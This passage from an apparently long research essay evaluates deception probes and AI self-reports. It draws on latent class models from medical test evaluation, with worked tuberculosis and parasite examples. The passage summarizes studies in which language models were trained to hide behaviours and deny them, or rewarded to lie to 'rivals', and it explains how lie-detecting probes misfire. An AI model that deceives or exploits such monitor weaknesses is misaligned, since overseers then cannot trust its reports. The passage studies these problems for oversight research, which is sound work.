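| Nemotron-3 Ultra and Kimi K3 | Probe level or ahead | Catches 53–97% of lies, with 0–7% false alarms |

In the Qwen family, the self-report does as well as the probe from 9 billion parameters up, so a researcher who used this probe to check those self-reports would have a reference no better than the measure under test. Among the smaller models, the probe ranks answers better than the self-report does, but its cut-off fails on two of them, the smallest Qwen model and Nemotron-3 Nano. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the cut-off so that 5% of honest training conversations would exceed it, but on those two models this probe and another complex one wrongly flagged 20% to 97% of honest answers.

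These results come from runs without the model's written reasoning. Including it raised every AUROC on the Nemotron models and Kimi K3. But the reasoning mentioned the hint in 98% to 100% of lies and only 60% to 74% of honest answers, so some of the gain may have come from this difference in the text.

### What an AUROC leaves out

Correcting for an imperfect reference requires the probe's sensitivity and specificity, which are undefined until someone picks a cut-off. The same AUROC is compatible with many pairs of these values. For example, two hypothetical probes could both have an AUROC of 0.90 and give honest answers scores that follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores on lies are also normally distributed, with a mean of 1.81 and a standard deviation of 1 for probe A, and a mean of 2.87 and a standard deviation of 2 for probe B.

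| False alarms | Specificity | Sensitivity of A | Sensitivity of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

The cut-off also changes how accurate a self-report appears when the researcher treats the probe's labels as the truth. Suppose that 20% of answers are lies, that the report has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.90, and that its errors are independent of probe A's. With the cut-off set at 20% false alarms, the report's apparent sensitivity is 0.51 and its apparent specificity is 0.86. With the cut-off set at 1%, apparent sensitivity rises to 0.81 because the probe flags fewer truthful answers as lies, and apparent specificity falls to 0.78 because the probe misses more lies.

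Even a carefully chosen cut-off may not work on new material. If all of probe A's scores were one point higher on another set of questions, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but the cut-off that gave 5% false alarms on the first set would give 26% on the new one.

Something like this may have happened in *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study by Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026). They trained models to have a hidden behaviour, such as assuming that the user is a woman, and to deny it when asked. They set each probe's cut-off to flag 1% of ordinary answers. Two probes both had a median AUROC of 0.75 on these models, but their median balanced accuracies were 0.52 and 0.65. The probe at 0.52 was barely better than chance at that cut-off, although its scores contained information about which answers were lies.

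That probe follows a design by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, who fitted one probe to contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and another to simple role-play. They reported a sensitivity of at least 96% with 1% false alarms. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the released code had set the cut-off from the scores of individual tokens pooled across all responses, rather than from each response's average score. Correcting this lowered sensitivity to 73.2%, so anyone who used the published figure to correct a self-report would have been far off.

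### The mix of easy and hard cases

Usher-Smith and colleagues describe a related problem in medicine, the spectrum effect, in which a test's accuracy changes with the mix of patients tested. Suppose a test detects 95% of severe cases of a disease and 50% of mild ones. Its sensitivity is 86% in a hospital where four in five cases are severe, and 59% in a screening programme where one in five is. Specificity also varies, because patients with a similar illness get more false positives than healthy volunteers do. Sensitivity and specificity therefore describe how a test performs in a particular population.

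Deception probes show the same effect on a larger scale. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, scored a standard probe for Gemma-2-9B on ten sets of honest and deceptive answers. Its AUROC was 0.984 on a game in which the model tries to convince a user of something, and 0.374 on questions that press the model to lie about facts it knows. The average across the ten sets was 0.689. They then fitted probes with other pairs of honest and deceptive instructions. The best single probe, selected on separate examples, averaged 0.721. Picking the best probe for each set after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797.

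The figure of 0.797 is inflated because the same data were used to choose the probes and to score them. When each set was split in half, the probe that scored highest on one half also did so on the other 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. Matching a probe to a kind of deception therefore helps, but not reliably.

In a sweep of 2,000 probes, the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the facts used in fitting. The low scores don't mean that the activations lacked the information, because probes that Natarajan and colleagues fitted and tested on the same kind of deception reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets.

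Honest answers that resemble lies are the hard cases for specificity. *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes*, a summary of the 2025 work, notes that the probe fires far less on text unrelated to deception, so it may partly detect deception as a topic. *Position* describes a direct test of this, using both probes from that work on Llama-3.3-70B. The test prompts lead the model to write false or deceptive-sounding text without trying to fool the user. In one, the model completes facts sarcastically, and in another, it plays an actor rehearsing a student's false excuse.

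Both probes flagged 87% to 100% of the answers in the sarcasm and recital sets and in a game of giving only wrong answers. They flagged less than 36% when the model had to translate or paraphrase a deceptive line. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant, the role-play probe flagged 96% of answers and the instruction probe 4%. The description of the experiment doesn't give the cut-off for flagging an answer, so these rates are more useful for comparing kinds of text than for estimating any probe's specificity in use.

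Even a small share of sarcastic answers can lower a probe's specificity substantially. If a probe flags 1% of ordinary honest answers and 90% of sarcastic ones as deceptive, its specificity is 99% on a set without sarcasm but about 90% on a set where a tenth of the honest answers are sarcastic. Using the 99% figure to correct a self-report's accuracy on the second set would badly distort the result.

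### Truth, role-play and obedience

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* examines more closely what the probes respond to. Its data set has 8,916 answers from three models, half given as the ordinary assistant and half in one of 15 roles, such as a flat-earther or a Ptolemaic astronomer. The researchers tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, and a new one of their own.

At first they scored each answer under the prompt that had produced it. Every false answer came from a prompt that assigned a role, so a probe could succeed by detecting the role. They therefore also placed the true and the false answer under the same role prompt. For example, in the data set that puts truth in conflict with obedience, they asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The probe had to rank "(13)", which is true but in the wrong format, as more truthful than the correctly formatted but false "[11]".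 The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

| What the probe learned from | Own prompts | Same role prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
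| Statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last row shows the new probe. Its training data include questions for which the prompt orders the wrong answer, much like Kaiser and Enderby's forced prompts, so a probe can't fit the data by tracking obedience instead of truth. Because the new probe was built to pass the obedience test, its score under the shared role prompt is better evidence that the change helped. There are probably other confounders, though. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests for known confounders almost perfectly but still scored 0.171 under the shared role prompt.

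The two studies also define lying differently. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* defines it relative to what the ordinary assistant believes, so a false claim by a medieval physician is a lie. In *Position*, a false claim by a medieval peasant is honest because the character doesn't know better. If a probe flags both claims, the first counts as a correct detection and the second as a false alarm.

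### When the prescribed answer coincides with the truth

A probe can also score perfectly on honest cases and fail on every lie. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows this with a game. The prompt contains a secret value, 0 or 1. A user claiming to be an ally or a rival then asks the model for it, and the model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing this way until it gave rivals the false answer every time.

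With an ally, the true value and the answer the game prescribes are always the same. A probe fitted only to ally trials therefore gets the same labels whether the researcher wants it to detect the truth or the prescribed answer. With a rival, the two labels are opposites. Swapping the labels turns every correctly ranked pair into a wrongly ranked one, so for this probe on rival trials

AUROC for the truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

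At the model's final layer, the probe's AUROC for the truth on rival trials averaged 0.006 over three training runs, which means it ranked nearly every pair of trials backwards. A probe that Jayabahu fitted to ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true value was still recoverable. Someone who saw only the 0.006 might have concluded that the model had learned to hide it.

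The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the labels. The prompt also states the secret value, so the probe may just be reading a stored copy of it. In a version where an instructed model had to work out the value by comparing two numbers, a probe fitted to both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers. But no model in that version reliably deceived rivals.

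The ally-only probes did not reverse on two other models, scoring 0.815 and 0.969. Those models had learned to give rivals the same value whatever the truth was. A probe's accuracy on honest cases cannot predict how it will score on rival trials. For one wording of the instructions to Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared a probe fitted under that wording with a probe fitted under another. Both classified the held-out ally trials perfectly, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

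A probe that has learned the answer a model was trained to give is one of the worst references for checking self-reports, because when the model gives that answer and it is false, the probe makes the same error. Researchers can fix this by including labelled lies in the data used to fit the probe, but they have none for questions such as sentience.

### Whether an elicited belief is a gold standard

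The labels in these studies have errors too. In the MMLU experiment, the label comes from the model's own answers, so it is itself a kind of self-report, although about the world rather than the model. Repeating each question makes the label more reliable, but a model that picks a certain letter 90% of the time still has a 35% chance of picking it ten times in a row. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* uses five repetitions, which such a model would pass 59% of the time, but it also discards questions that the assistant gets wrong.

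A model's belief may also change between the two times it is asked, because the answer key is evidence as well as pressure and might persuade it. Its new answer would then be sincere but mislabeled as a lie. If this happened in a tenth of the supposed lies, a perfect lie detector would appear to have a sensitivity of 90%. The near-perfect AUROCs on larger models suggest either that such cases are rare or that both measures respond to the change of answer, whether or not it is a lie.

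The follow-up question doesn't have this problem. It is about whether the model would have given the same answer without the key, and the researchers had observed the model answering without the key ten times. The label is therefore close to a gold standard for that question, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model lied.

Cooney and colleagues point out that any attempt to verify a model's belief is circular. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says means detecting a lie, so researchers can only test lie detectors on lies that some method can already catch. In their study, they kept a lie only if the model's written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. Another model that read this reasoning achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.82, well above the probes, and they attribute part of its lead to this selection. Medical researchers call this incorporation bias, which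 occurs when the test being evaluated is also used to help decide who has the disease.

Evidence from behaviour can reduce the circularity. Cooney and colleagues tested the models that had a hidden belief about the user's gender on new tasks that depended on that belief, such as translating a first-person sentence into French, where the grammar differs for men and women. Models built from one base model used the trained gender in 60% of cases, and those built from the other did so in 78%. This test doesn't require the model to say what it believes, but it only works for beliefs that affect some other task.

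Elicitation also needs a neutral setting. Hollinsworth and colleagues count an answer as a belief if the model gives it once they remove the pressure to say otherwise. An experimenter can remove pressure that comes from an answer key, but if training has taught a model to deny being sentient, that pressure is present in every conversation. If the model were asked ten times and denied it each time, the label would be identical to the self-report, which would then score 100%.

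## Two tuberculosis tests in two populations

For a state like sentience, researchers have neither labelled cases nor a probe with known error rates. Hui and Walter's *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980) gives a method for diagnostic tests that needs neither. If researchers apply two tests to everyone in two populations, and the disease is more common in one than in the other, the results can be enough to estimate the sensitivity and specificity of both tests and the prevalence in both populations, without assuming that either test is always right.

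### The school district and the sanatorium

Hui and Walter compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the Tine test, which was new at the time. In both, doctors treat a patch of skin on the arm and check it after 48 hours. A hardened swelling above a fixed size counts as positive. The data came from two earlier studies, one in a school district in the southern United States and one at the Missouri State Sanatorium.

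| | Both positive | Mantoux only | Tine only | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School district | 14 | 4 | 9 | 528 | 555 |
| Sanatorium | 887 | 31 | 37 | 367 | 1,322 |

If we treat the Mantoux test as the truth, the Tine test has a sensitivity of 14/18, or 0.78, in the school district and 887/918, or 0.97, in the sanatorium. Its specificity is 0.98 in the school district and 0.91 in the sanatorium. The Tine test seems to miss far more cases in the school district. Hui and Walter's model instead explains both rows with one set of error rates (standard errors in brackets):

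| | Mantoux | Tine |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.966 (0.007) | 0.969 (0.006) |
| Specificity | 0.993 (0.004) | 0.984 (0.006) |

The estimated prevalence is 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium. With these values, we would expect about 3.6 of the four people in the school district's "Mantoux only" cell to be Mantoux false positives and 0.4 to be cases that the Tine test missed. The Tine test's apparent sensitivity of 0.78 was low mostly because of the Mantoux test's errors.

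Hui and Walter checked their estimates against 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture. The Mantoux test missed 3.0% of them and the Tine test missed 3.3%, compared with estimates of 3.4% and 3.1%. The agreement is good, but the patients came from the same study as the sanatorium data, and the check doesn't cover false positives.

A simpler method does nearly as well here. We can treat the Mantoux test as perfect and estimate the Tine test's false positive rate only from the school district and its false negative rate only from the sanatorium. This gives a false positive rate of 1.7% and a false negative rate of 3.4%, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% from the model. The simpler method works when the disease is very rare in one population and common in the other, while the model requires only that the prevalence differ between them.

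### The latent class model

The model is called a latent class model because the true state, or class, of each person is hidden. It assumes that every person, or every trial with a language model, belongs to one of two classes, S = 1 or S = 0. Within each class, the two measures err independently, so the probability of a pair of results is the product of two separate probabilities. For a self-report R and a probe P, these are:

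| Report and probe | If the state is present | If the state is absent |
|---|---|---|
| R = 1, P = 1 | Se(R) × Se(P) | (1 − Sp(R)) × (1 − Sp(P)) |
| R = 1, P = 0 | Se(R) × (1 − Se(P)) | (1 − Sp(R)) × Sp(P) |
| R = 0, P = 1 | (1 − Se(R)) × Se(P) | Sp(R) × (1 − Sp(P)) |
| R = 0, P = 0 | (1 − Se(R)) × (1 − Se(P)) | Sp(R) × Sp(P) |

Nobody can see which column a trial belongs to. The probability of observing a pair is therefore a mixture of the two columns, weighted by the prevalence π of the population:

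Pr(pair) = π × (entry if present) + (1 − π) × (entry if absent)

The likelihood is the probability of all the observed results under a given set of error rates and prevalences. We calculate it by raising each pair's probability to the power of the number of times the pair occurred, then multiplying these powers across all pairs and both populations. The estimates are the error rates and prevalences that maximize the likelihood. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, write the same likelihood for any number of tests, with one more factor in each product for every extra test.

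### Why two tests need two populations

With K tests, each population's table has 2^K cells. The proportions in the cells add up to 1, so 2^K − 1 of them are free to vary, and G populations give G(2^K − 1) free proportions. The unknowns are K sensitivities, K specificities and G prevalences, or 2K + G in total. We need at least as many free proportions as unknowns.

| Tests | Populations | Free proportions | Unknowns |
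|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| 2 | 10 | 30 | 14 |

With two tests in one population, many different sets of error rates fit the data equally well, so researchers have to add outside information, usually as prior distributions. A second population adds three proportions to the data but only one unknown, its prevalence. The last row is for *Test characteristics of the tuberculin skin test and post-mortem examination*, a study of bovine tuberculosis that divided Northern Ireland's cattle into ten areas.

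This count depends on each test having the same error rates in every population. If the error rates differed between populations, every population would add five unknowns but only three proportions, so two tests would never be enough, however many populations we used.

With three tests, a single population can be enough to estimate the error rates. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) gives an example in which three radiologists examined the chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills for thickening of the lung lining. The model estimates that the radiologists missed 24%, 36% and 25% of cases. Treating the majority opinion as the truth lowers these figures to 14%, 25% and 16%, partly because each radiologist's own vote counts toward the majority. The model's figures are imprecise, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage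 points, because few of the men had the condition (about 5%, by the model's estimate).

### A report and a probe on two sets of prompts

Suppose that a self-report has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90, and that a probe has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. A researcher records both on two sets of 1,000 prompts. The target state is present in 20% of trials in set A and 60% in set B, but the researcher doesn't know this. The expected counts are:

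| | Both positive | Report only | Probe only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 142 | 78 | 198 | 582 |
| Set B | 386 | 74 | 234 | 306 |

Scored against the probe, the report has a sensitivity of 142/340, or 0.42, in set A and 386/620, or 0.62, in set B. Its specificity is 0.88 in set A and 0.81 in set B. All four figures underestimate the report's true accuracy. The researcher might conclude that the model is better at detecting its own state in set B, although the report's true error rates are the same in both sets.

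The latent class model recovers the true values. Researchers often fit it with the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm. The algorithm uses the current estimates to calculate how likely each trial is to have the state, uses those probabilities to calculate new estimates, and repeats.

For example, we could start by guessing that both measures have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80, and that the prevalence is 0.3 in set A and 0.5 in set B. In set A, the probability that the state is present when both measures are positive is then

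(0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.87

The algorithm therefore counts the 142 trials in that cell as 124 with the state and 18 without it. It counts the 78 "report only" trials as 23 with the state and 55 without it, and divides the other cells in the same way. The error rates are then simple fractions of these counts. After one round, the report's estimated sensitivity and specificity are 0.72 and 0.89, the probe's are 0.88 and 0.76, and the estimated prevalences are 0.22 and 0.54. Further rounds move the estimates more slowly until they reach the true values.

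With two measures and two populations, we can also solve the problem by hand, which shows where the information comes from. Let J = Se + Sp − 1, which is 0 for a measure no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. A measure's positive rate is (1 − Sp) + π × J, so it changes between sets by J times the difference in prevalence, which we can call d. The report's positive rate rises from 0.22 to 0.46 and the probe's from 0.34 to 0.62:

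d × J(R) = 0.24 and d × J(P) = 0.28, so d² × J(R) × J(P) = 0.0672

The measures also agree more often than chance would predict, because both respond to the state. Under conditional independence, the share of trials in which both are positive exceeds the product of their positive rates by π(1 − π) × J(R) × J(P). This excess is 0.142 − 0.22 × 0.34 = 0.0672 in set A, and 0.386 − 0.46 × 0.62 = 0.1008 in set B. Dividing both by 0.0672 removes the J terms:

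π(A) × (1 − π(A)) = d² and π(B) × (1 − π(B)) = 1.5 × d²

Since π(B) = π(A) + d, these two equations give d² = 0.16. If d is 0.4, the prevalences are 0.2 and 0.6, J(R) is 0.24/0.4 = 0.6, and J(P) is 0.28/0.4 = 0.7. The report's false positive rate is 0.22 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.10, so its specificity is 0.90 and its sensitivity is 0.70. The same calculation gives the probe a specificity of 0.90 and a sensitivity of 0.80.

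### Label switching

But d could also be −0.4. In that solution the prevalences are 0.8 and 0.4, the report has a sensitivity of 0.10 and a specificity of 0.30, and the probe has a sensitivity of 0.20 and a specificity of 0.10. This is the same solution with the names of the two classes swapped, so "present" now means "absent". It fits the counts equally well, and no amount of data can rule it out. Statisticians call this label switching.

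Hui and Walter rule out the mirror solution by requiring that the standard test do better than chance, meaning that its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. Knowing this about one of the measures is enough. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) fits a latent class model to the verdicts of several language models acting as judges, and chooses the labels that agree best with the majority vote. With only a report and a probe, there is no majority when the two disagree.

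It is safe to assume that a skin test doctors already use does better than chance, but this may not be safe for a probe. Jayabahu's probe, fitted only to trials in which the model was honest, ranked almost every pair of trials backwards when the model lied. If a model has also learned to deny a state exactly when it is present, its self-reports are reversed too. The usual rule would then pick the mirror solution, and both the probe and the self-reports would appear accurate.

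### Why the prevalences must differ

If the state were equally common in both sets, d would be zero and the two tables would have the same expected shares. The second set would then add no information, even though six proportions would still seem enough to estimate six unknowns.

A small difference in prevalence is nearly as bad as no difference. With prevalences of 0.2 and 0.6 and 1,000 trials in each set, the standard error of the report's estimated sensitivity is about 0.03, roughly twice what it would be if the researcher could observe S. With prevalences of 0.20 and 0.25, the standard error is about 0.29, so the estimate is almost useless. The report's positive rate then rises by only 0.03 between the sets, and chance could easily produce a change that large.

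### Which state the two measures share

The model assumes that every trial belongs to one of two classes, that each measure has the same error rates in both populations, and that the two measures err independently within each class.

The method finds the two classes that best explain the pattern of results, and these may not match the state the researcher had in mind. *Evaluation of the accuracy of the IDvet serological test for Mycoplasma bovis* (Marquetoux, Vignes and colleagues, 2023) applied Hui and Walter's method to a cattle infection in New Zealand. It used a blood test for antibodies, which can stay positive after an animal recovers, and a throat swab for the bacterium's DNA. At the manufacturer's cut-off, the blood test's estimated specificity was 95.3%. But only 0.18% of 20,174 ordinary beef cattle tested positive on the blood test, so its specificity for past or present infection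 must be at least about 99.8%.

Marquetoux and colleagues attribute most of this gap to the definition of the disease. The two tests together pick out animals with an active infection, so the model counts a recovered animal with antibodies as a false positive. When they constrained the blood test's specificity to match its value in the ordinary cattle, the model's infected class moved closer to meaning "ever infected". The estimated prevalence rose from 5.9% to 11.6% and the swab's estimated sensitivity fell from 42% to 23%, although the test results were the same.

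A report and a probe could similarly both respond to something other than the target state. If both respond to the topic of pain, the latent classes may separate conversations about pain from other conversations, and the latent-class model will estimate how well each measure detects the topic. Bertrand, Bénichou and colleagues (2005), in *Hui and Walter's latent-class reference-free approach*, compared the method with standard ones and concluded that it may be more useful for assessing agreement than for assessing diagnostic performance.

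Two classes may also be too few, because the state may come in degrees. If it does, both measures will tend to miss the weak cases, so their errors will not be independent.

### What counts as two populations of prompts

For the method to work, the state must be more common in one set of prompts than in the other, and each measure must detect it equally well in both sets. Researchers also have to define the sets without using the report or the probe.

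This is hard to achieve because whatever makes a state more common may also change the error rates. Walter and Irwig describe a study of schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, that assumed tests miss fewer cases where the disease is more common, because infections there are also heavier. Similarly, distressing conversations might induce a negative state both more often and more strongly than mild ones, which would make both the report and the probe more sensitive. False positive rates can vary too. *Latent class evaluation of the performance of serological tests*, a study of brucellosis in Tanzania, notes that other infections that trigger the same tests may be more common in some groups of animals than in others. Sarcasm and role-play could cause false positives in a deception probe in the same way.

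Even the two skin tests don't have fixed error rates. By Hui and Walter's estimates, the tests should agree in 94% to 98% of people at any prevalence. In *Comparison of Mantoux and Tine Tuberculin Skin Tests in BCG-Vaccinated Children*, a study of young children with suspected tuberculosis, they agreed in about 86%. Lunn and Johnson (1978), in *Comparison of the tine and Mantoux tuberculin tests*, gave both tests to 307 people. The Mantoux test was positive in 59% of them, while the Tine test was positive in 3.9% and doubtful in another 15.5%. Hui and Walter's error rates would predict a positive Tine result in about 60%. Some of the gap may come from different rules for reading the tests, which would also change the error rates.

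Changing the framing of the question is an especially poor way to create two populations. The document that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added to their prompt greatly raised the report's sensitivity but not how often the state was present. Changing the topic or task can affect the probe just as badly, as Natarajan and colleagues found for a deception probe.

The spectrum effect is a further problem, because sets with different mixes of prompts can have different average error rates. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) studies this problem for language models that judge whether AI agents have completed a task. It cites an analysis in which three judges recognized 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest records of an agent's actions, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Judges would therefore be less sensitive for an agent that tends to produce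 long records. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, Ameur and colleagues corrected every agent's success rate with the same average error rates. The corrected rates were biased by up to 0.245 and never put the agents in the right order in 250 runs.

*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (Slote and Lee, 2024) adapts Hui and Walter's method to machine-learning classifiers. Slote and Lee suggest using natural groups, such as data from different regions. Where there are none, they split the data by clustering. Clustering seems risky for probes, because clusters of prompts or activations would probably follow topic and style, which are likely to affect the error rates.

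A better approach might be to mix the same kinds of prompt in different proportions. A researcher could include a false answer key, like the one Hollinsworth and colleagues used, in 20% of the prompts in one set and 60% in another. If the model lies on half the prompts with a key and never otherwise, the prevalence of lying is 10% in the first set and 30% in the second. The lies are of the same kind in both sets, so the report's sensitivity should be the same in both, and so should the probe's. But the mix of honest answers differs, because 11% of them in the first set and 43% in the second come from prompts with a false key. If the report or the probe gives more false alarms on those prompts, its specificity will differ between the sets.

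### Whether the measures err independently

Hui and Walter consider it reasonable to assume independence for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their own example uses two skin tests, for which the assumption is less convincing. Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025), in *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy*, write that researchers rarely, if ever, think the assumption is valid in clinical practice. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops it for panels of language models, because the models share training data, and obtains ranges instead of single estimates. A report and a probe come from the same network, and if they share errors, the latent class model will generally underestimate both error rates.

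### An exact fit with a wrong assumption

With two measures and two populations, the model uses all six proportions to estimate six unknowns, which leaves no data to test its assumptions. It can fit the observed counts exactly even when an assumption is false.

Suppose that the report's sensitivity in the earlier example is 0.70 in set A but only 0.50 in set B, perhaps because set B covers a topic on which the model has learned to deny the state. Everything else stays the same. The expected counts in set B become 278, 62, 342 and 318, and the model gives these estimates:

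| | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Report, sensitivity | 0.70 in set A, 0.50 in set B | 0.46 |
| Report, specificity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probe, sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probe, specificity | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Prevalence in set A | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Prevalence in set B | 0.60 | 0.67 |

These values reproduce all eight counts exactly, and none of them looks suspicious. But the estimated sensitivity is lower than both true values. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, on designing a trial of a test for bovine tuberculosis, warns that a shared estimate would be biased in opposite directions in the two groups, which would put it between the true values. The probe's false positive rate is also underestimated, at 6% instead of 20%.

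Adding a third set of prompts would leave two proportions for testing the fit. Walter and Irwig caution that such tests may have little power, and that a poor fit doesn't show which assumption has failed. A good fit doesn't prove that the assumptions are correct, either. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite studies in which latent class models with different assumptions about dependence all fitted well but gave different sensitivities and specificities.

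Marquetoux and colleagues found another check that works even with two populations. Their blood test produces a number, so they could move its cut-off and refit the model. This should change the blood test's estimated error rates but not the swab's error rates or the prevalences. The estimates of the swab's error rates and the prevalences stayed nearly constant when they divided the cattle between New Zealand's North and South Islands, but shifted when they divided them by age or type of farm. The shifts suggested that at least one test's accuracy varied between those groups.

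Researchers can easily run the same check with probe scores and numerical self-reports, but it matters which cut-off they move. In the faulty example, moving the probe's cut-off would not reveal the fault. As long as the probe's error rates are the same in both sets at each cut-off, J(P) cancels out of the equations for the prevalences and for the report's error rates, so these estimates stay at the same wrong values.

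Moving the report's cut-off can expose the problem. Suppose a looser cut-off raises the report's sensitivity to 0.80 in set A and 0.70 in set B and lowers its specificity to 0.80 in both. The probe's estimated specificity then falls from 0.94 to 0.85, and the estimated prevalence falls from 0.33 to 0.25 in set A and from 0.67 to 0.63 in set B, although neither the probe nor the prompts have changed. A researcher therefore has to move both cut-offs to check both measures, but the report's cut-off can't be moved if the only self-report is a recorded "yes" or "no".

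## Two parasite tests in one population

Researchers often have only one population, or can't defend the assumption that each measure is equally accurate in two populations. Two tests in one population give only three free proportions for five unknowns. Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal (1995) still obtained estimates in *Bayesian Estimation of Disease Prevalence and the Parameters of Diagnostic Tests* by adding what experts already knew about the tests.

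Their data cover 162 Cambodian refugees who arrived in Montreal in 1982 and 1983 and had two tests for *Strongyloides*, a parasitic worm. A stool examination is positive only if someone sees the parasite under a microscope, so false positives are rare but the test misses many infections. Serology, a blood test for antibodies, finds more infections but can also react to other parasites or stay positive after a cure.

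| | Stool positive | Stool negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serology positive | 38 | 87 | 125 |
| Serology negative | 2 | 35 | 37 |
| Total | 40 | 122 | 162 |

The estimated prevalence is 25% by stool examination and 77% by serology. Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, show how differently one could explain the same results. If the stool examination is perfect, serology has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 29%. If serology is perfect, the stool examination has a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 95%. All 162 people could even have been infected, but only if the two tests tended to miss the same people, because with independent errors we would expect both tests to be positive in about 31 people, and they were positive in 38.

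### What the experts added

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of an unknown is before anyone looks at the data. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling gives the posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is afterwards.

Experts at the McGill Centre for Tropical Diseases helped set 95% ranges for each test's sensitivity and specificity. The stool examination's ranges were 5–45% for sensitivity and 90–100% for specificity. For serology, they were 65–95% and 35–100%. Nobody knew much about the prevalence, so Joseph and colleagues treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible.

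They turned each range into a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose two parameters work like counts from an imaginary earlier study. For example, the prior for the stool examination's specificity is Beta(71.25, 3.75), which carries as much information as 71.25 negative results from tests of 75 uninfected people. The table gives medians, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Prior | Stool alone | Serology alone | Both tests |
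|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.50 (0.03–0.98) | 0.74 (0.41–0.98) | 0.80 (0.23–0.99) | 0.76 (0.52–0.91) |
| Stool, sensitivity | 0.24 (0.07–0.47) | 0.30 (0.21–0.47) | | 0.31 (0.22–0.44) |
| Stool, specificity | 0.95 (0.89–0.99) | 0.95 (0.88–0.99) | | 0.96 (0.91–0.99) |
| Serology, sensitivity | 0.81 (0.63–0.92) | | 0.83 (0.73–0.92) | 0.89 (0.80–0.95) |
| Serology, specificity | 0.72 (0.31–0.96) | | 0.58 (0.22–0.94) | 0.67 (0.36–0.95) |

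Using both tests narrows the interval for prevalence considerably. But the estimate of 76% is closer to serology's figure than to the stool examination's 25% mainly because the experts believed that stool examinations miss most infections. The counts are equally consistent with a stool examination that makes no errors.

### How the Gibbs sampler works

No simple formula gives these posteriors, so Joseph and colleagues drew random samples from them with an algorithm called the Gibbs sampler. If we knew the prevalence and the error rates, we could calculate each person's chance of being infected. If we knew who was infected, we could estimate the prevalence and the error rates by counting. The sampler alternates between these two easy problems:

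1. Choose starting values for the prevalence and the four error rates.
2. For each cell of the table, calculate the probability that a person in it is infected, and use that probability to draw a random number of infected people.
3. Add these numbers to the imaginary counts in the priors, and draw a new prevalence and new error rates from the resulting beta distributions.
4. Repeat the second and third steps thousands of times.

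Suppose that the current values are the medians in the last column of the table. The probability of infection for someone who is positive only on serology is then

(0.76 × 0.69 × 0.89) / (0.76 × 0.69 × 0.89 + 0.24 × 0.96 × 0.33) = 0.86

A typical draw would therefore classify about 75 of these 87 people as infected. If the draws for all four cells give 124 infected people, 39 of them with a positive stool examination, the sampler draws the next value for the sensitivity of the stool examination from Beta(4.44 + 39, 13.31 + 85), which has a mean of 0.31.

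The Gibbs sampler draws many values for each unknown, whereas the EM algorithm produces a single best estimate. The spread of those values shows how uncertain the unknown is. Joseph and colleagues ran 20,500 rounds, discarded the first 500 and took their medians and intervals from the rest.

### Where the posterior returns the prior

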